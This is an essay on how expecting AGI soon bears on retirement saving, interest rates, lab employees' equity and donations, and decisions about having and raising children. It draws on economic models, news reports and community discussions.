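A dollar spent today is worth 1 to her, so she should save it, leaving aside taxes and impatience.

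Her answer depends mostly on the 10% chance of low wages. If she moves that 10% to abundance, the total falls to 0.62 and she should spend the dollar. Saving and spending are equally good when the chance of low wages is about 4%. The risk of catastrophe matters far less. Doubling it to 40%, and reducing the chance of abundance by the same amount, lowers the total only from 1.61 to 1.59, because savings are nearly worthless in both futures.

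She should also doubt her guess about what savings would be worth in the low-wage future. In the table, a saved dollar is worth 10 there. If it were worth less than about 4, perhaps because governments taxed capital heavily to support people without jobs, she would be better off spending.

Many American employers add to what their staff pay into a 401(k), the standard workplace pension. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) lists losing that money as the first cost of opting out. If her employer matched every dollar, she should save even if she ruled out the low-wage future, because the total of 0.62 would double to 1.24. The usual 10% penalty for taking money out early matters less. Even if AI took her job at 35, the penalty would lower the original total only to about 1.5.

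### Why interest rates should already be high

Three economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have the same incentives. In both cases there is less money to lend and more demand for it, which pushes up the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

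*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. *ρ* is how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues set *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to *ρ*, raising the rate to about 8% even if growth stayed at 2%.

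Actual rates were far below these levels. The American government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds paid 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%, a guaranteed loss after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AGI was a long way off or bonds were badly mispriced. They thought the data were decisive evidence against timelines of under ten years. Anyone who expected AGI sooner could borrow at low rates or bet on rates rising.

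The best evidence that people save less when they expect to die early comes from medicine. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy, and people then saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how extinction risk itself affects interest rates.

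One objection is that AI might enrich only a small group, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year couldn't happen without benefiting people widely. The first point is good, but the second is less convincing, since an economy could grow very fast while most of the gains went to whoever owned the data centres.

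Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth brings. People have less reason to save if it brings more of the same goods, but they may want to save more if it brings things nobody can buy today, such as a drug that slows ageing. The bond investor PIMCO adds that AI could lower interest rates for some years by making people anxious enough to save more.

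In theory, long-term bond yields should rise if a new AI model convinces investors that AGI is closer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, found that long-term American yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Perhaps investors had hoped for better models, or perhaps they weren't thinking about AGI at all.

Long-term yields have risen in 2026, but economists disagree about the cause. In May, a Reuters columnist thought yields might finally be reflecting AI spending. In *Think Six Months Ahead*, published in August, Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, blamed inflation and government finances, and expected successful AI to push rates down. Kirchner suggests in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* that Halperin would perhaps find the rise too small to reflect AI that transforms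 growth. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve officials are also debating AI's effect on rates.

The interest-rate argument is therefore decent evidence that few investors in 2022 expected explosive growth or extinction. It is weak evidence about whether they were right, because bond traders had no access to lab research and many had probably never considered either possibility.

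### When owning things matters more than working

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a case where people who expect AGI save more, whereas Chow and colleagues assume they will save less. In the model, AI replaces human labour and richer households control more of the AI labour, so households compete to build up wealth before AGI arrives. They accept lower returns on capital, because owning it also secures them a share of the AI labour, but they lend money only at a high rate. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

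Expecting AGI should therefore raise interest rates whichever of the three futures people have in mind, though the last would make them save rather than spend. This makes the low rates of 2022 stronger evidence that investors weren't expecting AGI, because expecting one of these futures wouldn't explain them.

In San Francisco, the same idea appears as a fear of joining the "permanent underclass", people who have too little capital when AI takes their jobs and can never earn more. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in *AI’s permanent underclass problem*, found a "San Francisco consensus" among engineers, founders and investors that AI would shift wealth and power to AI companies and people who already own capital. According to Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate*, the venture capitalist Deedy Das estimated that about 10,000 employees of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI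 and Nvidia had each made well over $20 million in five years. He wrote that people outside that group felt left behind.

City Journal suggests reading the phrase as status anxiety among white-collar workers. It cites the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that the phrase spread among tech workers who worried about ending up merely well-off. That seems right about people earning $500,000 a year, but it doesn't answer the economic argument, which would apply more strongly to people with no savings.

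The fear that only a fortune will be enough is harder to justify. If capital earned 30% a year after AGI, $10,000 would become about $138,000 in ten years, so modest savings could become worth a lot. If returns were much lower, AI probably wouldn't have replaced most human work so quickly. The main uncertainty is political, since owners of capital might keep nearly everything, or voters might tax it and share the proceeds. Anthropic addresses this possibility in its US policy proposals, which include a tier of measures for severe disruption, when work might no longer provide an income.

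### Who has stopped saving?

The best-known person to have stopped saving for retirement is Nate Soares, who works outside the labs as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He has a 401(k) from Google, which he left in 2014, but hasn't paid into one for about ten years, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). He puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%.

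That belief alone wouldn't justify his choice not to save, because in the pension example a small chance of low wages outweighs a large chance of catastrophe. But Soares also told his interviewer that he was "not really an AI job apocalypse guy". If he gives the low-wage future almost no weight, not saving is consistent with his other beliefs.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doesn't work at a lab either. In May 2023, then in his late twenties, he told Marketplace that he wasn't saving for retirement. But he wanted to be financially prepared for an AI-enabled war or some other disaster, which is a reason to keep money accessible rather than spend it.

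Parents need college savings sooner than they need a pension. Those such as the economist Anton Korinek, whom Marketplace interviewed for the same report, have to guess whether a degree will still be worth paying for when their children are eighteen. Families with American college savings accounts also pay a penalty on investment gains they spend on something else, so parents who are unsure may prefer an ordinary account.

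Musk is the only current lab leader known to have told the public not to save. In January 2026 he told listeners of the podcast Moonshots, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement", according to Market Realist's *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement* (2026). He expected that within ten or twenty years AI would create such abundance that retirement savings wouldn't matter. He also warned that a world where nobody needed to earn a living could bring social unrest, according to Fortune.

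This is poor advice for most people. Musk was worth more than $720 billion at the time, so his retirement is safe even if he is wrong. Fortune cited a survey in which fewer than half of Americans could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. When a Business Insider newsletter asked readers about his advice, roughly 94% of about 200 respondents planned to keep saving (*Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*).

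When Miles Brundage left his job as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness in 2024, he wrote that AI could, within "years (not decades)", make it easy to retire early with a high standard of living, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI senior safety staffer leaves company to write unbiased warning*. He himself planned to keep working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, said in a Business Insider feature, *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, that he has less money each year than the year before. The feature also described a researcher at a small safety-focused lab, who used the name Henry and was building a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000. Henry gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. Neither man worked at a frontier lab when he spoke. No current frontier lab employee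 appears to have said publicly that they have stopped paying into a pension.

Experts have skipped pensions before because they expected the world to end. In the late 1950s the military analysts Daniel Ellsberg and Alain Enthoven, then in their late twenties, declined the RAND Corporation's generous retirement plan because they thought nuclear war would come first. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes Ellsberg's account. Ellsberg lived to 92, but that doesn't prove he had the odds wrong, because nobody would be around to tell the story if the war had happened.

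In November 2026 a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, asked whether anyone there had stopped saving (Annapurna, 2026, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*). The first two people to reply argued for saving. One pointed out that a person with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. The other thought fear of a permanent underclass was a reason to save more.

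### A job and savings on the same bet

Pension contributions are a small part of many lab employees' finances because they own shares in their employer. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees together held a reported $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but the typical employee probably has much less, because people who joined early received shares when they were cheap. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after four months, before any of his shares vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

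Most of this wealth isn't yet cash. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) notes that existing shareholders received only about $2 billion of the nearly $120 billion buyers paid in the share offering and a private sale alongside it. Current and former staff, along with directors and consultants but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million more shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, on the first day of trading. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Staff and other investors must wait to sell the rest of their shares, which the company is releasing in stages from December 15.

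OpenAI's staff have depended on private share sales for cash. In June Fortune described competition for Anthropic's privately traded shares as "rabid" and reported that OpenAI's were less in demand.

Even a complete record of share sales wouldn't show when staff expect AGI. An engineer who expects catastrophe might sell to enjoy the money while she can. One who expects AI to make capital more valuable might keep every share. A third might sell half because financial advisers recommend it, without thinking about AGI.

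The advisers have a good case. Cameron Rogers of Angeles Wealth Management, interviewed for *Advisors tell AI equity holders* (Greenberg, 2026), cited a J.P. Morgan study of companies whose shares fell by at least 70% and never recovered. Over half had been profitable at their peak, and analysts had rated them "strong buy". Rogers therefore advises people to decide in advance how much of their family's future they want to depend on one company, then sell in stages by a fixed rule.

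If AI automates a lab employee's job, her employer will probably be worth more, so her shares can replace her salary. But if AI disappoints and investors stop paying for data centres, she could lose her job and most of her savings in the same month. A programmer at a bank has a better reason to own AI shares, because her job doesn't depend on the AI boom continuing and the shares would still gain value if AI replaced her.

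Staff saw a mild example of the second risk in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, was down more than 5%, according to figures published with Tiarsmith's article. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that had listed six months earlier, had already fallen sharply, and that employees who kept theirs had lost money. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30, about a fifth lower. That was still above the offer price of $83, and most staff had paid far less than that, so the fall reduced their expected wealth but was not a disaster.

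### Giving it away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They would keep about $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. That is more than a family could easily spend, so the pledge is compatible with almost any AGI forecast.

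The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. It matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares, so an employee can direct more money to charity by giving shares than by selling them and donating the cash. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Donors who expect AGI soon, like the 30-year-old with a pension, have to decide whether to spend now or save. Money meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be spent before it happens. Money for the very poor is also more useful now if AI is about to make everyone rich. But if AI leaves billions of people without wages, a donor who waits could have far more to give when those people need it most. Chow and colleagues suggest that donors who think the bond market is wrong about AGI could borrow at low rates and spend the money immediately.

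Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, expects AI donors to act faster than earlier tech billionaires because of the sense of peril and promise around AI. Few of those earlier billionaires have given away most of their money. Adam Nash says AI staff are already giving. He runs Daffy, which manages charitable accounts for Anthropic employees, so he sees some of the evidence but also benefits from the trend. Money can stay in such an account for years after the donor has claimed the tax deduction, so a rise in deposits wouldn't show that charities were receiving more.

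There is almost no evidence of what typical lab employees do with their money. Nobody appears to have published how many pay into a pension, how much of their wealth is in their employer's shares, or whether those who expect AGI soon save less than their colleagues. Pension records alone wouldn't settle the last question, because American law caps most workers' own 401(k) contributions at $24,500 in 2026. Someone with several million dollars in shares might skip that contribution because of their beliefs about AGI, or just because they don't want to do the paperwork. A survey that asks staff when they expect AGI could help by also asking about their total savings and spending, preferably both before and after they can sell their shares.

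## Having children

Putting off having children because one expects AGI is harder to reverse than stopping saving for the same reason, because a person who waits may find that she has waited too long. Most people who have written publicly about this choice belong to the AI safety community and don't work at frontier labs. Lab leaders have mostly talked about it in interviews, and much more cheerfully.

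People who argue about having children before AGI often have different concerns in mind. Some fear that a child's life would be short, some that a baby would take time from work that might prevent a catastrophe, and others only want to wait until the outlook is clearer. The fear of a short life depends less on when AGI arrives than on how likely it is to go badly. If a woman is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and go well, AGI gives her no reason to think her child will die young.

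### Would the child have a good life?

In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, a parent who works in the effective altruism movement and not at a lab, argues that a reasonably happy life cut short is better than no life. She thinks most children enjoy themselves by about age one, so even another five or ten years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. Few children would tell their mother otherwise, so their answer is only weak evidence against the fear that they would resent her for having them.

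One would-be parent wrote online that the joy of childhood depends on hope for the future, so a doomed child's happiness would be false. Several parents replied that small children enjoy books and games without thinking about the future. That seems true of a four-year-old, but less true of a teenager who reads the news.

Another objection is that nobody chooses to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. The cases differ because that child would miss out on what other children get, whereas extinction would end everyone's life at once. Parents in the past also had children despite similar odds, since for most of history about half of all children died before 15. If humanity had a 50% chance of dying out within twenty years, with the same risk each year, a baby born now would have about a 54% chance of turning 18.

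The comparison is imperfect because parents in the past could hope that some of their children would survive even if others died. An AI catastrophe would probably kill all of a family's children or none.

Few people at the labs have publicly put the risk that high. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% for the next decade. At 10% per decade, the baby would have about an 83% chance of turning 18.

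Much of the disagreement about having children is about the chance that AI will kill people in the next few decades. One young writer, who thought everyone would more likely than not be dead within twenty years, published an essay mourning the family he had hoped to raise. A critic who worked in AI replied that he could very probably raise one in a fairly normal way if he wanted to. It later turned out that the critic put the chance of AI killing his family in that time at far below 1%.

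Wise assumes that the worst case is death, and admits she hasn't worked out what to think about futures in which people survive but suffer terribly. One commenter doubted that a reasonably happy life was a safe assumption, and wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings and their children would say. Wise's argument is convincing if the danger is a quick death, but it isn't enough for anyone who takes the worse futures seriously.

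Parents' own fear also matters in deciding whether to have children. In September 2026, Molly Kinder had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye and was walking home from her children's school in Washington when she read warnings from AI insiders that the technology could cause human extinction. Kinder studies AI's effects on jobs and knew the subject well, but *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) quotes her as saying, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." An argument that her child's life is worthwhile anyway would not have comforted her much.

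### An infant and an urgent job

Even a short parental leave seems like a large loss to someone who expects her work to matter for only two more years. Wise thinks it is acceptable for people to make big personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, and also acceptable for them to care more about the work than about fulfilment at home. She doesn't really believe that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to prove their dedication by not having children. Her compromise is to spend a lot on childcare, which is much easier on a lab salary than on a nonprofit one.

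Parents who have tried to work out how having children affects their careers disagree. One parent in the effective altruism movement guessed that having a child would leave the good they did over their lifetime about the same, but said they might be biased. Another decided against a second child after raising their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%.

An expectant parent who had spent about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organisations in AI safety, made a narrower argument for delaying parenthood. Parents can cope with the exhaustion of the first one to three years because it ends, the parent argued, so someone who thinks disaster may well be two years away has a good reason not to spend that time pregnant or looking after an infant.

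A simple calculation assumes that each of the first two years with a baby makes a parent as much worse off as each later year makes her better off, and that the risk of catastrophe is the same every year. Considering only her own happiness, she would still expect to gain from having the child unless that risk is above about 29% a year, which means a 50% chance of catastrophe within two years. If the hard period lasts four years, the threshold falls to roughly 16% a year. Hardly any forecaster gives odds that bad, and the arrival of AGI counts as a catastrophe only if it goes wrong.

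The early years may also be better than people expect. One mother had assumed a baby wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world had ended the next day, and she later became pregnant with her second child. Parents who feel the opposite are probably less likely to post about it.

### The trouble with waiting

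Suppose a 32-year-old woman wants a child but would rather wait until AGI arrives and she can see how it turns out. The table shows how long she might wait if AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The last row uses the LEAP experts' median of 2050.

| Her median time to AGI | Chance that it arrives within two years | Chance that she is still waiting at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 16% |
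| 5 years | 24% | 33% |
| 10 years | 13% | 57% |
| 24 years | 6% | 79% |

Suppose her chance of having a baby is 90% if she starts trying at 32 and 65% if she starts at 40, roughly what demographers have estimated for couples who try for several years without treatment. If her median forecast for AGI is five years away, she has a 33% chance of losing those 25 percentage points, so waiting lowers her chance of having a child by about eight points. If her median is ten years, the loss is about fourteen points. Both figures leave out the smaller losses if AGI arrives when she is, say, 37.

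Many people would accept a loss of eight points, at least if they wanted only one child. The bigger danger is that she won't stop waiting at 40. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and it hasn't arrived by the time she is 34, her median estimate for its arrival will still be five years away, and she will have as much reason to wait as she had at 32. The same will be true at 38 and at 42, but her chance of conceiving will fall every year. She can avoid this by deciding now at what age she will stop waiting, whatever the labs are predicting by then.

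Her forecast might also change by about 2030, when she would be only 36. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and a lack of chips slows progress, she would have good reason to expect a long wait for it.

The arrival of AGI might not make the future much clearer, though. In 2024 Altman said many of the dangers lay between AGI and superintelligence, so a woman who put off having children until AGI arrived could then have the same reason to wait for superintelligence.

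Freezing eggs makes it less risky for a woman to delay having children, because frozen eggs don't age, but it doesn't guarantee a baby. People with short AGI timelines have discussed it little. One commenter on Wise's essay mentions freezing eggs or sperm "just in case", but only as an aside while arguing that children should get used to the idea of small families, since resources per person might be scarce after AGI.

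AGI might remove the age limit on having children. Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI-accelerated biology would put reproduction fully under people's control. This is a poor reason for a woman in her thirties to wait, because she would need the technology most if AGI came late, and then the technology would probably be late too. Eggs she had already frozen would still be available in that case.

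Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence division, wants to wait to have children until brain-computer interfaces such as Musk's Neuralink "start working", according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's AI Boss Is Putting off Parenthood* (2026). The brain adapts most easily in the first seven or so years of life, so he thinks children who grow up with an implant would learn to use it in ways adults never could. Neuralink's first trial, in an estimated 15 adults with paralysis, should finish in 2031. Nobody has shown that such implants are safe in a developing brain.

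Even if Wang is right about the technology, his argument doesn't require him to wait until it works. A child born three or four years before then would still be well within the seven-year window when it arrived. He also has more time to wait, because men's fertility declines later and more slowly than women's, although a partner his own age would face the same limit as the woman in the example.

### Reasons to hurry

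Short timelines can also be a reason to have children sooner. Parents who start now will have more time with their children if a catastrophe comes. If AI instead transforms society within a few years, parents may need a lot of time and attention to cope, and a six-year-old takes less of both than a newborn.

Some people go further and call having children a free bet, because the children will have wonderful lives if AI goes well, and having had them won't matter if it kills everyone. The second claim is wrong, since the deaths would matter to the children, and parents would suffer from expecting them. The argument also omits outcomes in between, such as mass unemployment or a war over AI, in which a family might badly need money it hasn't had time to save.

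Expecting AGI soon also doesn't help anyone find the right partner. In *Cultivating agency*, the writer Asparouhova explains that her decision to have children depended on personal growth, a suitable partner and financial security. Someone who rushes to have children before AGI, without these in place, could regret it for decades if AGI comes late.

Asparouhova, a critic of the AI safety community, thinks its members absorb the idea that children are a burden, or future victims, without weighing it as a moral question. She blames a feeling of helplessness. She argues that people who believe humans can solve the world's problems would see children as people who will help solve them. This argument works better for climate change than for AGI, because a baby born in 2027 could be a climate scientist in 2055 but would be in nursery school if AGI arrived when Hassabis expects. Asparouhova partly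 anticipates this objection, suggesting in a footnote that people worried about AGI may believe strongly in what the present generation can do and much less in what the next one can.

### What lab leaders say and do

In the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell asked the heads of AI companies whether it was still safe to have children. The answers largely amounted to yes, Lee reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said it was "a really good time to have children" and that she might have another.

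Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts* reports that Altman was reading books every night about how to raise a child, hoped to do a good job, and wasn't worried about children growing up with AI. The interview is probably from before his son's birth in February 2025, since it sounds as if his child hadn't been born yet.

Altman's decision to have a child is at least consistent with what he said. When his son was born, he was predicting AGI during President Trump's term, so he expected it before the boy turned four. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he’s a dad now* (Smith, 2025) reports that he later told Bloomberg fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities". People had told him they were glad he had a child because he would now make better decisions for humanity. He didn't quite agree, saying he had really wanted to get it right before and still did.

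He also expects AGI to give people more time and resources, and hopes that family and community "will become far more important in a post-AGI world", according to The Mainstream. He calls himself "extremely kid-pilled", meaning that he is now very enthusiastic about having children. Lifeboat Foundation's *Inside the new baby-boom movement that’s taken hold of Silicon Valley* quotes him as saying, "Of course I'm going to have a big family", and notes that he invests in experimental fertility technology. It doesn't link either to AGI. The same article reports that Musk, who had 13 children at the time, supports the movement to raise birth rates because he fears that society will collapse without more babies.

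Money alone probably wouldn't bring back large families. Asparouhova notes that many rich countries have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population steady, and that the American rate was 1.71 in 2019. Free time might matter more, since working parents usually have little of it. Altman's prediction depends on AGI letting people work less without making them poor, which the labs can't promise.

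Lab leaders' optimism about having children isn't much of a guide for other people. They can afford any amount of childcare, and a company president would find it awkward to tell the public that her product had made it unsafe to have a baby. Their own decisions to have children are better evidence, but they show only that some people with short timelines still have children, not how often short timelines make people hesitate.

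Nobody appears to have published data on how many children lab employees have, how many they want, or whether AGI has changed their plans. There doesn't seem to be a good survey of the wider AI safety community either. The nearest equivalent is a 2020 survey, cited by Asparouhova, in which a quarter of childless adults gave climate change as a major or minor reason for not wanting children. Even birth figures from the labs would be hard to interpret, because many of their staff are young, work long hours and live in one of America's most expensive cities. Researchers would have to ask people directly, and preferably ask them again after their forecasts had changed.

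### School, chatbots and what to tell the children

People who already have children face a milder form of the same uncertainty. Wise compares them to parents in 1750 who were raising their children to be good blacksmiths and shoemakers just before the factories came. But she points out that abandoning those trades in 1750 would have been a mistake, because factories took a long time to replace them. She doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal life.

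Her children go to school as usual, because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home, even if school turned out to be useless as preparation for work. She takes them travelling more, sometimes in term time, and the family got kittens. These choices are sensible under almost any forecast, since none would do much harm whether AGI came in 2028 or 2060.

Deciding what children should learn outside school is harder. Wise thinks that in many futures, nothing parents teach will matter or what would help is too strange to predict, so she prepares her children only for the futures in which ordinary skills still count. A friend of hers suggested children shouldn't build their self-image around a career. One commenter planned to leave his children assets and social status and teach them to build and repair things, because he feared hard work would no longer let anyone move up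 in society.

Parents disagree most about how much contact children should have with AI. Wise keeps hers away from chatbots for now because she worries that a child could fall in love with one or end up "in some weird headspace". Another parent, who commented on her essay, lets an eight-year-old use ChatGPT as a tutor for maths and English and says he loves it. Altman "constantly" asked ChatGPT for advice when his son was a newborn, and he has said that his children will "never be smarter than AI" (Freedman, 2025, *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*). Other lab employees have said little in public about how they are raising or schooling their children.

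Wise hasn't told her children much about the risks from AI. One of them went through a phase of checking the window for asteroids after learning what happened to the dinosaurs. When Wise wrote the essay, they couldn't really imagine anything worse than the pandemic, and they seemed more upset about pandas losing their habitat.
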